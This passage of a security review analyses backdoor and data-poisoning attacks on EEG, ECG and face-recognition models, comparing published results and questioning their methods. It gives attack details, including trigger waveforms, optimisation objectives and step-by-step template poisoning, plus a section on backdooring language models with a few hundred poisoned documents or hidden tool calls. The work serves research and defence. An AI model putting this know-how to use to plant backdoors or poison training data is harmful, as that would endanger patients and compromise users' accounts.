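where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of the target class. Jiang and colleagues reason that if trials with so little influence can create a backdoor, more influential ones probably can too. This isn't convincing, because they calculate the influence with the original label, $y=0$, and the attacker then changes it to 1. For a trial with $f(x)=0.02$, the factor in front of $x$ goes from 0.02 to −0.98. For an uncertain trial with $f(x)=0.5$, it goes from 0.5 to −0.5. The rule therefore finds trials that have almost no influence before relabelling and close to the maximum afterwards, which is a better reason to expect it to work.

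This rule behaves like the confidence rule because, by the formula, the change when $y=0$ is small mainly when $f(x)$ is small, which is when the model is confident.

Confident trials may all lie close together, so Jiang and colleagues also combined each of these two rules with the scatter rule by putting the scores on a common scale and adding them.

### Success at a 5% poisoning rate

The researchers used four two-class datasets: one of P300 responses, one of error responses and two of imagined hand movements. Each person in turn served as the new user, and everyone else's recordings formed the borrowed data. The model had to classify the new user's trials without any labelled examples from that user. They repeated the procedure five times with EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN, which has a single convolutional block.

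Their trigger was a 200-millisecond pulse repeated every second. Meng and colleagues had found pulses with this period relatively ineffective on error-response and motor-imagery data, so the trigger left room for improvement. The table gives the average success rate over the four datasets.

| How the attacker chose trials | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
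| At random | 82.8% | 68.1% | 27.0% |
| Most scattered | 87.4% | 82.8% | 50.6% |
| Cluster representatives | 89.0% | 86.4% | 57.9% |
| Most confident | 91.2% | 86.6% | 46.1% |
| Least model change | 92.3% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Most confident and scattered | 92.6% | 89.0% | 61.9% |
| Least model change and scattered | 92.7% | 88.9% | 62.3% |

Every selection rule beat random choice on average, and the gain was largest where random choice worked worst. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two rules based on predictions generally do better than the two based on distance. This held for EEGNet and DeepCNN, but both distance rules did better for ShallowCNN. Combining the two kinds of rule raised ShallowCNN's success rate by about 14 to 16 points over using prediction rules alone, but made almost no difference for EEGNet.

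The worry about outliers has some support. On the P300 data, poisoning the most scattered trials gave an attack success rate of 80.9% against EEGNet, compared with 83.2% for randomly chosen trials. Against a support vector machine, choosing the most scattered trials also did worse than random choice on both the P300 and the error-response data.

Small differences between the rules mean little, because the paper reports only averages, not how much results varied between runs. After poisoning, clean accuracy rose by up to six points on one motor-imagery dataset, for no obvious reason, and fell by up to six points on the other for ShallowCNN.

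Careful selection can also backfire. The pulse attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against a model that used common spatial patterns followed by a support vector machine. On one dataset, random poisoning left this model's accuracy at 79.0%, close to its clean value of 79.5%, but the selection rules lowered it to between 65.6% and 72.6%. This model barely detects the pulse, so the poisoned trials act as ordinary labelling errors, and the rules had chosen especially damaging ones. An attacker who wrongly expected a neural network would have planted no backdoor and caused a drop in accuracy that the developer could notice.

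The waveform mattered more than which trials were poisoned. With irregular pulses on randomly chosen trials, success averaged 97% for EEGNet, 93% for DeepCNN and 84% for ShallowCNN, higher than any selection rule achieved with the regular pulse. The paper doesn't state whether the irregular pulses started at a random point in each trial, as the regular ones did. A fixed start would make them easier to learn.

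A 1 Hz sine wave also worked, reaching 98.3% for EEGNet on motor-imagery data that the researchers had filtered to 8–30 Hz. That filter should remove almost all of the wave, so either the researchers added the triggers after filtering, or the filter left a trace where the wave started and stopped. If they added the triggers after filtering, an attacker who injects the same wave through the electrodes would probably fail.

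### Changes on the victim's side

Jiang and colleagues next assumed the developer had labels for 20% of the new user's trials, and retrained the whole network on those trials. This fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but often didn't remove it. The attack's average success rate on EEGNet fell from 82.8% to 47.7% when the poisoned samples were chosen at random, and from 92.7% to 68.7% with the best selection rule. On ShallowCNN, it fell to 4.7% with random selection and 37.6% with the best rule.

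Success rates varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. With EEGNet, the best rule for each dataset succeeded 80% to 91% of the time on the error-response and motor-imagery data, but only 22% on the P300 data. The researchers attribute the low success to low pulse amplitudes in the P300 data and the first motor-imagery dataset, but EEGNet's rate on that motor-imagery dataset was 91%. The amount of clean data may be a better explanation. A fifth of one person's recordings is about 660 trials in the P300 data, 68 in the error-response data, and 29 and 40 in the two motor-imagery datasets.

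Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the trials as well as the originals, gave no consistent protection. The researchers tried adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening some channels. Frequency shifts reduced the attack's success rate against DeepCNN on the P300 data from 79.0% to 48.6% when the poisoned trials were chosen at random. Added noise raised the rate against ShallowCNN from 31.8% to 56.6%. The original poisoned trials stay in the training set, and any altered copy with a recognisable pulse gives the model another example of the trigger.

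When the researchers selected trials with one network and attacked another, success rates stayed far above those of unpoisoned models. But they did not compare these results with those from randomly chosen trials, and they poisoned 10% of the data, a rate at which careful selection already had less of an advantage. The test therefore doesn't show that selecting trials with a different network works better than random choice.

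The rules also need an attacker who can see and edit many people's recordings. A dishonest volunteer can only choose among their own trials.

### A share or a number

EEG researchers state the size of an attack as a percentage, but 5% corresponds to quite different numbers of trials across the data of Jiang and colleagues. The P300 and error-response counts below are estimates, because the team discarded some trials to balance the classes.

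| Dataset | Borrowed trials | 5% of them | EEGNet, random choice | EEGNet, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | about 8,500 | about 420 | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Error response | about 2,900 | about 150 | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| Motor imagery 1 | 1,152 | 58 | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Motor imagery 2 | 1,200 | 60 | 73.4% | 85.7% |

The P300 attack used seven times as many poisoned trials as the motor-imagery attacks, yet it did not succeed more often than both. Because the pulse amplitudes also differed, this comparison cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned trials or on their share of the training set. Jiang and colleagues found that success rose quickly as the poisoning rate went from 1% to 10%, and Meng and colleagues had varied the rate over the same range. Both poisoned more of the same recordings, so the number and the share rose together. To separate them, a researcher would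 have to hold the number of poisoned trials fixed and add more clean ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and increased the training text roughly in proportion to model size. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

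Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they are trained on, but that can't explain this result because the model's size was fixed.

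The number of poisoned samples needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in a language model, with the numbers of poisoned and clean examples varied separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

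Results from DNA models are harder to reconcile with these findings. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) reports poisoning two models trained on DNA sequences. No trigger had a detectable effect until poison made up about 0.35% of the training data, and the triggers that worked at all were fully effective by 1%. These percentages applied to both models even though their training sets differed in size, which suggests that the share of poisoned data matters. But the poison increased steadily during each run, and two models are too few to establish a rule.

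### Why EEG may behave differently

An attacker who uses a pulse as an EEG trigger may need more poisoned samples as the clean dataset grows. The pulse resembles electrical interference, which occurs in ordinary recordings with every kind of label, so each additional clean recording may contain counterexamples to the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. A language model's trigger phrase can be a string that appears nowhere in the clean text, in which case more clean text adds no counterexamples.

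A pulse also differs from a phrase in that it can be present but too faint to detect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives how strong a trigger must be when poisoned samples make up a fraction $\pi$ of one class. As $\pi$ becomes small, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a model with fixed features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for one that learns a feature suited to the trigger.

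Suppose a pulse of 0.3 standard deviations is enough when the poisoned fraction is 5%. At 0.05%, the model with fixed features would need a pulse of 3 standard deviations, and the model that learns its features would need about 0.95. The smaller pulse is much easier to hide, but it is still about three times as high as the pulse needed at 5%. In experiments on three image datasets, networks that learn their features also needed weaker triggers.

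Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the language-model results, but it doesn't predict a constant number of poisoned samples. Their calculation assumes unlimited training data, so it includes only the poisoned fraction. As a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned trials would still need a gradually stronger trigger.

The number of passes through the training data also differs. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of learning steps on poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, and their fine-tuning tests used only one pass. EEG networks usually go through a small dataset many times. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 64 trials, so at a 5% poisoning rate each batch contained about three poisoned trials, and almost every step reinforced the trigger. Adding clean data without adding poisoned trials would spread the poisoned ones over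 more batches, but the network would still see each one repeatedly.

### Foundation models trained on pooled recordings

The choice of which samples to poison, and how many, matters most for EEG foundation models because their training sets are so large. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 55 of these models. Most learn by reconstructing hidden parts of unlabelled recordings combined from public datasets. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes one model trained on about 60,000 hours of EEG from 92 datasets and 25,000 people.

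An attacker would have to contribute 3,000 hours to supply 5% of those recordings. If a few hundred short segments were enough, one volunteer could provide them in a single session.

Developers screen the recordings for quality. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, developers commonly exclude people with very noisy signals or unusually poor task performance, and channels with persistent artefacts. A faint pulse in a few segments would probably pass this screening. Some developers also re-reference to the average of all electrodes, but this would not remove a pulse confined to a few of them.

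Active poisoning doesn't transfer directly to most of these models, because an attacker cannot change labels that the training never uses. The attacker could instead add the trigger only to recordings of one brain state, such as seizures, and hope that the model learns to represent the trigger and that state alike. MIRepNet is closer to what Jiang and colleagues attacked. Its developers trained it on 50,355 motor-imagery trials, aligned each person's data by the same method and used the movement labels as part of the training objective. An attacker would have to poison about 2,500 of those trials to reach 5%, whereas the 58 that sufficed on one small motor-imagery dataset would be about 0.1% of them.

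We found no study from 2026 or earlier that tested poisoning an EEG foundation model. Recent security work on these models concerns changes to their inputs at test time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests six of them, all trained on clean data, on disturbed inputs. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) used publicly released EEG models to compute evasion attacks that also fooled private models adapted from them. The attacker had no access to the private models, so adaptation had preserved some of the original models' weaknesses.

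A planted weakness might carry over in the same way, depending on how developers adapt the model. If they train only a new final layer, the rest of the network stays unchanged and keeps any response to the trigger. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that training only the final layer often isn't enough for good accuracy, so many developers will have to retrain the whole network. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, retraining on clean trials weakened the backdoor, and did so most on the dataset with the most clean trials.

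## Attacks on ECG models

Many portable ECG monitors record a single channel. A trigger that mixes channels, like the spatial filter used on EEG, cannot work on these recordings, so attackers have to change the waveform, the labels or the model itself.

### A short cosine wave

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran their own backdoor experiment for *SoK*, a survey of security research on medical AI. They used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a 2017 competition and attacked the winning entry, a 13-layer convolutional network with four output classes. The target class was atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, so a successful attack would raise a false alarm.

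The trigger was a cosine wave of fixed amplitude that covered 2% or 5% of the recording. In a 30-second recording, 2% is 0.6 seconds, which is shorter than one heartbeat at 70 beats per minute. With this shorter trigger, the attack success rate was 0% when the poisoning rate was 1%. When the poisoning rate was 5%, the success rate was 97.67%, and accuracy on ordinary recordings fell only from 85.08% to 83.05%. With the longer trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate was nearly 100%.

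The jump suggests that the network needs a minimum amount of poison before it learns the trigger as a general rule. The clean network fitted 98.57% of its training recordings, so it got about 1.4% of them wrong. If only 1% of the recordings are poisoned, the network can fail to fit them with little effect on its training accuracy, or memorise them one by one. At 5%, failing to fit them lowers accuracy more, and the cosine wave is the one feature they all share. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could have checked how the network labelled the poisoned recordings it had trained on. If it labelled those as atrial fibrillation but did not do so for new recordings with the trigger, it had memorised them.

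An exact 0% is slightly odd for a classifier that is wrong on 15% of recordings, so the researchers may have excluded recordings it already mistook for atrial fibrillation. The figure still indicates that the wave by itself causes few false alarms.

The experiment can't establish the threshold for ECG in general. The two poisoning rates correspond to at most about 85 and 430 recordings, and one dataset can't show whether the threshold depends on the number of poisoned recordings or their share of the data. It probably also depends on the length and amplitude of the wave. It certainly isn't the same for all biosignal models, because a 1% poisoning rate was enough for the pulse in the P300 experiments.

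The attacker in this experiment is a criminal who has put malware on the system that stores the recordings. The attacker doesn't know the network's design but can alter some of the training data and, later, the recordings to be diagnosed. Because the attacker adds the wave to a file, the attack avoids the losses that Ono and colleagues encountered when they injected signals into a real ECG circuit.

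### Hospitals that train together

Federated learning would let hospitals train a model together without exchanging patients' recordings. The server usually combines the updates from the participants, called clients, by FedAvg, a weighted average. If client $k$ has $n_k$ recordings and arrives at parameters $w_k$, the new shared model is

$$w=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k,$$

where $n$ is the total number of recordings held by the clients in that round. A malicious client can poison its own data, but honest clients dilute its effect on the average.

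Chang and colleagues repeated their cosine attack with 100 simulated clients. The server picked 20 at random in each of 100 rounds, so if 20% of all clients were malicious, each round included four malicious clients on average. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Malicious clients | Each poisons 10% of its recordings | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 22.8% | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| 30 of 100 | 24.2% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
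| 50 of 100 | 17.0% | 47.9% | 71.0% |

Attack success rose with the share of recordings that each malicious client poisoned, but it rose consistently with the share of malicious clients only in the last column of the table. Chang and colleagues write that it rises consistently with both.

How the attacker distributes the poison may matter more than the total amount. The attack had a 42.3% success rate when 20 clients each poisoned a fifth of their data, which is 4% of all the data if every client holds the same amount. Under the same assumption, 50 clients each poisoning a tenth of their data raises the total to 5%, but the success rate was only 17.0%. A client's model may never learn the trigger well enough to pass it on if little of its data is poisoned, much as the central model failed to learn it at 1%.

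But the results are noisy, so differences of ten points in the table may mean little. The federated model's accuracy was 70.2% without an attack, 60% to 63% with 20 malicious clients, and 66% to 71% with 30. There is no obvious reason why adding attackers should improve accuracy.

The attack success rate was also much lower than the 97.67% achieved in central training with a 5% poisoning rate. One possible reason is averaging. Another is that the federated model had learned less overall, as its clean accuracy was 15 points below the central model's. The lowest success rates in the table are also hard to interpret without a baseline for a clean federated model.

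### Splitting the network between client and server

In split learning, the client runs its recordings through the first few layers of the network and sends the results, with the labels, to a server that holds the remaining layers. The server calculates the error and returns the gradients that the client needs to adjust its layers. Clients take turns, which is slow. Split federated learning lets them work in parallel, and a second server averages the clients' layers after each round.

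Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, tested label flipping on a split federated learning system. The attack used no trigger and was meant to make the model perform worse. They took 26,490 heartbeats of five types from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a standard collection of 48 half-hour recordings, and divided the half used for training equally among five clients.

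In the untargeted attack, each malicious client gave all its heartbeats the same label. In the targeted attack, it relabelled only the type that the model recognised best, giving it the label of the type recognised second best. A distance-based version also relabelled one type, but gave it the label of the type whose waveform differed most from it. The table gives overall accuracy, which was 88.9% without an attack.

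| Malicious clients | Layers held by each client | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 86.99% | 88.23% | 87.99% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 33.87% | 83.19% | 76.67% |
| 1 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 75.00% | 87.42% | 79.77% |
| 2 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 26.50% | 82.62% | 75.46% |

Two of these values, 76.67% and 26.50%, don't match the drops printed beside them in the paper, which imply 78.67% and 25.50%. These differences don't affect the conclusions.

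With two layers on the client, adding a second malicious client increased the accuracy loss from two points to 55. The wrong labels alone don't explain such a large loss. If the clients had similar mixtures of heartbeats, about 60% of the labels for every type were still correct, so a model that learned the most common label for each type would have lost little accuracy. Averaging layers that clients had fitted to contradictory labels may have made training unstable, but Zahir-Ismail and Shukla don't examine this.

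They conclude that untargeted poisoning is the greater threat to the system. But it also changed far more labels, since the other two attacks relabelled only one of the five heartbeat types. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a targeted attack. If the five types were equally common and the whole drop from 88.87% to 83.19% fell on the relabelled type, the model would have missed an additional 28% of those heartbeats. This could harm a patient with that arrhythmia more than a model too inaccurate for any hospital to use.

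The untargeted attack should also be easy to notice, because clients in this design send their labels to the server, and an attacking client reports a single type of heartbeat for all its patients.

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla found larger losses when clients held three layers, and suggest that controlling more layers gives the attacker more freedom, though they compared only two ways of splitting the network. They also describe an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but that attacker has to know which heartbeats the complete system recognises best in order to choose the labels.

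### Altering a downloaded model

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, put a backdoor in an ECG model before Chang and colleagues ran the cosine experiment that they present as pioneering work on ECG backdoors. In the earlier attack, the attacker downloads a published model, changes some of its weights and offers the result to others, who adapt it to their own task. Because the attacker never touches the victim's training data, a developer could inspect every training recording and find nothing wrong.

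The attack relies on developers freezing the first layers and training only the later ones. If the trigger makes the frozen layers produce the same internal values as a heartbeat of the target class, training the later layers on clean data does little to stop the attack, because they receive the same input in both cases.

The attacker first looks for suitable neurons. Neurons that are almost inactive on clean data are easy to exploit, but a defender may remove them. The attacker therefore picks neurons with fairly low activity that the model still needs for its accuracy, and whose weights hardly change when someone retrains the model. Next, the attacker computes a waveform $x$ for a short window of the signal that minimises

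$$0.7\sum_j\big(v_j-h_j(x)\big)^2+0.3\,E(x).$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the response of chosen neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is the response the attacker wants. $E(x)$ is the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal signals, so a low value means the altered signal is still close to normal by this measure.

Finally, the attacker retrains part of the model on examples with and without the trigger to link these neurons to the target class. Because the original data are unavailable, the attacker creates examples for each class by adjusting an average of public recordings until the model confidently assigns it to that class. Unlike in data poisoning, these examples stay on the attacker's computer.

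Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 100,389 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, aiming to make abnormal heartbeats look normal. Across two ECG networks, it succeeded 91% to 95% of the time on the data used to train the models and 98% to nearly 100% on other data. Accuracy without the trigger fell by no more than 3%. On one of the networks, the attack still succeeded 93.3% of the time against the defences it was designed to evade. When the researchers left out any one of their three refinements, this rate fell to between 38% and 45%.

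Both versions of the experiment turned the ECG into an image, either a picture of the curve or a square grid of its values. A patch in such an image may not correspond to anything an attacker could add to a live signal. The paper also gives no success rate for the triggers on unaltered models, which they might have misled some of the time because the attacker computes them to activate particular neurons.

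### Triggers produced by another network

A fixed trigger adds the same waveform to every recording, so a defender who finds it once can search for it in the others. Several researchers instead compute a different trigger for each recording. *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022) describes TimeTrojan, which treats trigger design as an optimization problem with several goals. The attack had a 100% success rate in most tests on six kinds of classifier and six datasets.

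The most detailed results on heart signals come from Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*. Their attacker trains a generator, a small network that receives a recording and produces a trigger to add to it. The trigger can't exceed 10% of the recording's range from lowest to highest value. The generator and a classifier $f$ take turns. With $G(x)$ for the recording with its trigger, $P$ for the recordings chosen for poisoning and $y_t$ for the target class, each round solves

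$$\min_G\sum_{x\in P}\ell\big(f(G(x)),y_t\big),\qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_f\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\sum_{x\in P}\ell\big(f(G(x)),y_t\big).$$

The first step finds triggers that push the current classifier toward the target class, and the second trains the classifier to respond to them. Alternating between these steps instead of solving the bilevel problem takes less computation, because the attacker never calculates how the fully trained classifier would change with the trigger.

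The researchers tested one attacker who controls the training and hands over the finished model, and another who only poisons 10% of the data. In the second case, the victim trains a new classifier on the poisoned dataset. They compared the generated triggers with two simpler triggers: a block of extreme values at the start of the recording and a repeating waveform like mains hum. The ranges below cover three types of network.

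| | ECG5000 (one channel) | Second ECG dataset (several channels) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poisoning | 94–95% | 86–87% |
| Success, block of extreme values | 55–56% | 59–62% |
| Success, mains hum | 75–76% | 77–80% |
| Success, generated trigger, data poisoning only | 84–89% | 81–84% |
| Success, generated trigger, control of training | 99.5–100% | 100% |

The attack was almost perfect when the attacker controlled training. With data poisoning alone, the generator beat mains hum by 9 to 13 points on ECG5000 and by 2 to 4 on the other dataset. Its bigger advantage is that its triggers are fainter, averaging about 1% of the signal's range on ECG5000, compared with 10% for the hum. However, the data-poisoning version lowered clean accuracy by about five points, which a developer with a trusted benchmark might notice.

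Again there is no baseline, which is a serious omission here because the first training step is essentially an evasion attack. Evasion attacks often fool other classifiers too, so some of the 84% to 89% might have occurred even if the victim had trained on clean data.

### Wearable sensors and muscle signals

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, retested the generator on other sensors. With one target class, its success rate averaged 93% on motion data for health monitoring, 99% on gestures and 90% on EEG recordings labelled by whether the person's eyes were open. When each recording had its own randomly chosen target, the rate fell to 23% and 12% on the two motion datasets and 79% on the EEG.

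They attribute this to the triggers disturbing the wrong frequencies. To find the right ones, they added a small wave of one frequency at a time to the data and measured how much the model's error rose. Recurrent networks were most sensitive to slow waves, and convolutional networks to faster ones. Their own attack, FreqBack, concentrates each trigger on the frequencies that most affect the victim's model, then retrains the model and repeats the process.

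With one target class, FreqBack succeeded 97% to 99.5% of the time on the same three datasets and lowered average clean accuracy by at most about one point. On the gesture data, it produced triggers for 352 training recordings in 19 seconds, while TimeTrojan took 34 hours. But the attacker must have the victim's model and control its training, as someone who sells a finished model would. The results don't show what a dishonest smartwatch user could achieve by contributing bad data.

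Chang and colleagues cite one attack closer to that case, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the model and flipped labels in the training data of wearable activity monitors. Their survey mentions muscle recordings only as a use of medical AI, and the only poisoning study it lists for electrical recordings of the body is on ECG.

### Who would gain, and who sees the trace

The target class determines who might want an ECG backdoor. A dishonest clinic could use a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation to justify treatment and bill for it, and a patient might want a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. Chang and colleagues point to a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. But fraud on this scale evidently doesn't require a backdoor. A clinic can bill for a service it never provided,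 which is much simpler than poisoning a dataset.

Motive and access also tend to belong to different parties. According to the survey, clinicians can usually submit recordings to a model but cannot change its training. Insurers have perhaps the strongest financial motive but little access to the model. A company that hosts the model has access, but researchers usually assume it will not change the model's behaviour. A realistic attack would probably need two of these parties to cooperate, or an intruder in the hospital's network.

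Whether a clinician would catch the error depends on its direction. A cardiologist who checks a false alarm for atrial fibrillation could easily dismiss it, even without noticing the cosine wave, because the wave takes up only 2% of the recording and the patient's real rhythm is visible in the rest. Chang and colleagues show a triggered recording that closely resembles a normal one, but they didn't ask clinicians to look for the wave.

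Wang and colleagues' attack aims to produce a false normal result, which is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to check it. At the average heart rate in their data, about 76 beats per minute, a day-long recording contains about 110,000 heartbeats. No clinician reads them all, and software often selects which ones to review. If a backdoor makes that software skip an abnormal heartbeat, clinicians may never look at that part of the trace, even if the abnormality would be obvious to them.

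## Attacks on biometric recognition

An attacker who fools a biometric system gets into someone else's account or building, which is a more obvious gain than any from attacking a heart monitor. Most published attacks target face and voice recognition, and far fewer target systems that use brain or heart signals.

A typical face recognition system has two parts. The first is a neural network that a developer trains once, on photographs of thousands of people. It turns any face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to photographs of the same person. The second part is the user's template, which here is either the embeddings of a few enrolment photographs or the average of those embeddings. The system accepts a new face if the similarity between its embedding and the template passes a threshold.

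The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of the user's own attempts that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate (EER), a common measure of a system's accuracy, is the value of the two rates at the threshold where they are equal.

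Poisoning a template compromises one account, while poisoning the network's training data can compromise every system that uses the network but requires access to the developer's data.

### Moving a template

Faces change with age, and cameras and lighting vary, so some systems keep adding accepted samples to the template. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) showed how an attacker can exploit these updates. The attacker claims to be the victim and presents a series of fake faces, each close enough to the current template to pass. Every accepted fake moves the template a little toward the attacker's own face, until the system accepts the attacker without any disguise. The template is a sequential learner like those Zhu treated as a control problem, with the fakes as control inputs.

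Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The victim's template is the average of $n=10$ photographs and lies at $(0,0)$, the attacker's face lies at $(1.8,\,2.4)$, and the system accepts and stores anything within a distance of 1 from the template. The attacker is 3 units away, so the system rejects them. The best fake lies as far toward the attacker as the system allows, at $(0.6,\,0.8)$. When the system accepts a sample $x$, it updates the template $\mu$ by

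$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\frac{x-\mu}{n},$$

which moves it to $(0.06,\,0.08)$. The next fake can then lie slightly further out. If $n$ stays at 10, every fake moves the template by 0.1. After 20 fakes it is 2 units from where it started and 1 unit from the attacker, who can now log in.

If the system instead averages all the samples it has ever accepted, $n$ grows by one with each accepted sample, and later fakes have less effect. A third kind of system keeps every sample separately and accepts a face that is close to any of them, so each accepted fake extends the accepted region by a full unit.

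| How the system compares a face | Fakes needed, attacker 3 units away | Attacker 4 units away |
|---|---|---|
| With an average, $n$ fixed at 10 | 20 | 30 |
| With an average of all accepted samples | 68 | 201 |
| With the nearest stored sample | 2 | 3 |

In general, if the system accepts fakes up to a distance $r$ from the template, moving the template a distance $D$ takes at least $nD/r$ fakes when $n$ is fixed and at least $n(e^{D/r}-1)$ when $n$ grows. (Biggio and colleagues print the similarity threshold in place of $r$, apparently by mistake.) A system that adapts faster is therefore easier to poison.

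The test used 2,400 webcam photographs of 40 people and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the system. With $n$ fixed at 10, most attacks replaced the victim's template completely within 10 to 20 fakes. The system accepted the attacker's undisguised face 10% to 20% of the time after five fakes, and close to half the time for most victims after ten. Victims had only slightly more trouble logging in after five fakes but much more after ten, so they might notice and enrol again. Averaging over all samples slowed the attack, as the formula predicts.

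Even without an attack, the system rejected several users more than half the time. Its threshold for updating was also so strict that most users' own photographs never changed their templates. Most users therefore gained nothing from the update procedure, although an attacker could still use it to gain access.

Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the template. For one attacker and victim, the attack worked starting from a similar photograph, such as one from a social network, but it needed more fakes. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, reported that attacks succeeded with several templates per user and with other comparison methods.

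These attackers present printed faces to the camera. If a system accepts a printed photograph, the attacker can print one of the victim and has little need to poison the training data.

### Glasses that change with each attempt

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) raise this objection and limit the attacker to what a person could wear in front of the camera, in this case glasses with specially coloured frames. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and knows the network, the comparison method and the threshold, but not the template.

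To design the glasses, the attacker looks for frame colours $\delta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i d_i\,\lVert f(x_i\oplus\delta)-f(y)\rVert+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+V(\delta).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ is the victim's photograph, and $x_i\oplus\delta$ is a photograph of the attacker with the glasses on. The weight $d_i$ is larger for photographs whose distance from the victim is unusual, which favours glasses that work about equally well in all of them. The other two terms penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

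The search produces a series of glasses frames, from ones that barely affect the attacker's embedding to ones that bring it close to the victim's. The attacker needs the weakest pair that the system will accept and can estimate which pair will work by rehearsing on other people's templates. These estimates were right about 80% of the time. As the victim's template moves toward the attacker's embedding, weaker glasses are enough, until the attacker needs none.

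Lovisotto and colleagues simulated 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, with ten enrolment photographs per victim. They used three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50), whose equal error rates without an attack ranged from 0.9% to 3.0%. The system never discarded a sample, but in some tests it gave recent ones more weight. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses.

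| Method of comparison | Weight of samples | After 1 fake | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average | More for recent ones | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | Equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | More for recent ones | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| One-class support vector machine | Equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
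| One-class support vector machine | More for recent ones | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

As in the two-dimensional example, comparing with the nearest sample is by far the riskiest method. But comparing with the average also failed within ten fakes, compared to 68 in the example, probably because real faces lie closer together relative to the threshold. ResNet-50's embeddings have a length of 1, and the system accepted distances up to 0.92 from the average. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, about 1.5 times the accepted distance. The template then has to move by about half the accepted distance, which takes eight fakes.

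Legitimate users would hardly have noticed the attack. False rejections barely changed, because the template still contained the victim's own samples. In an earlier experiment by Biggio's group, where the system discarded old samples, false rejections rose above 40% after five fake samples and above 90% after ten.

An attacker who doesn't know the target network can design the glasses on a different network, but this worked in only 5% to 30% of cases after ten fakes, depending on which two networks were used. Most failures came at the start, when no pair of glasses got the attacker accepted. The tests let the attacker practice on the target system, so a real attacker without that access would probably do worse.

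Lovisotto and colleagues appear to have added the glasses to existing photographs digitally rather than having people wear them. They cite Apple's Face ID as a product that updates templates after a successful login, but they did not attack it. The first fake has to fool the unpoisoned system, so the attacker has already broken in once. Poisoning then makes that access permanent and removes the need for a disguise.

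### Watching the direction of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a detector. Poisoned samples all have to lie in roughly the same direction from the template, whereas a user's own samples scatter. For each update the system calculates $\Delta_i=\mu-x_i$ and then compares it with the next one:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}.$$

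In the two-dimensional attack, all fake samples lie on one line, so the cosine is always 1. The system raises an alarm when the cosine exceeds a threshold and removes the suspicious samples from the template.

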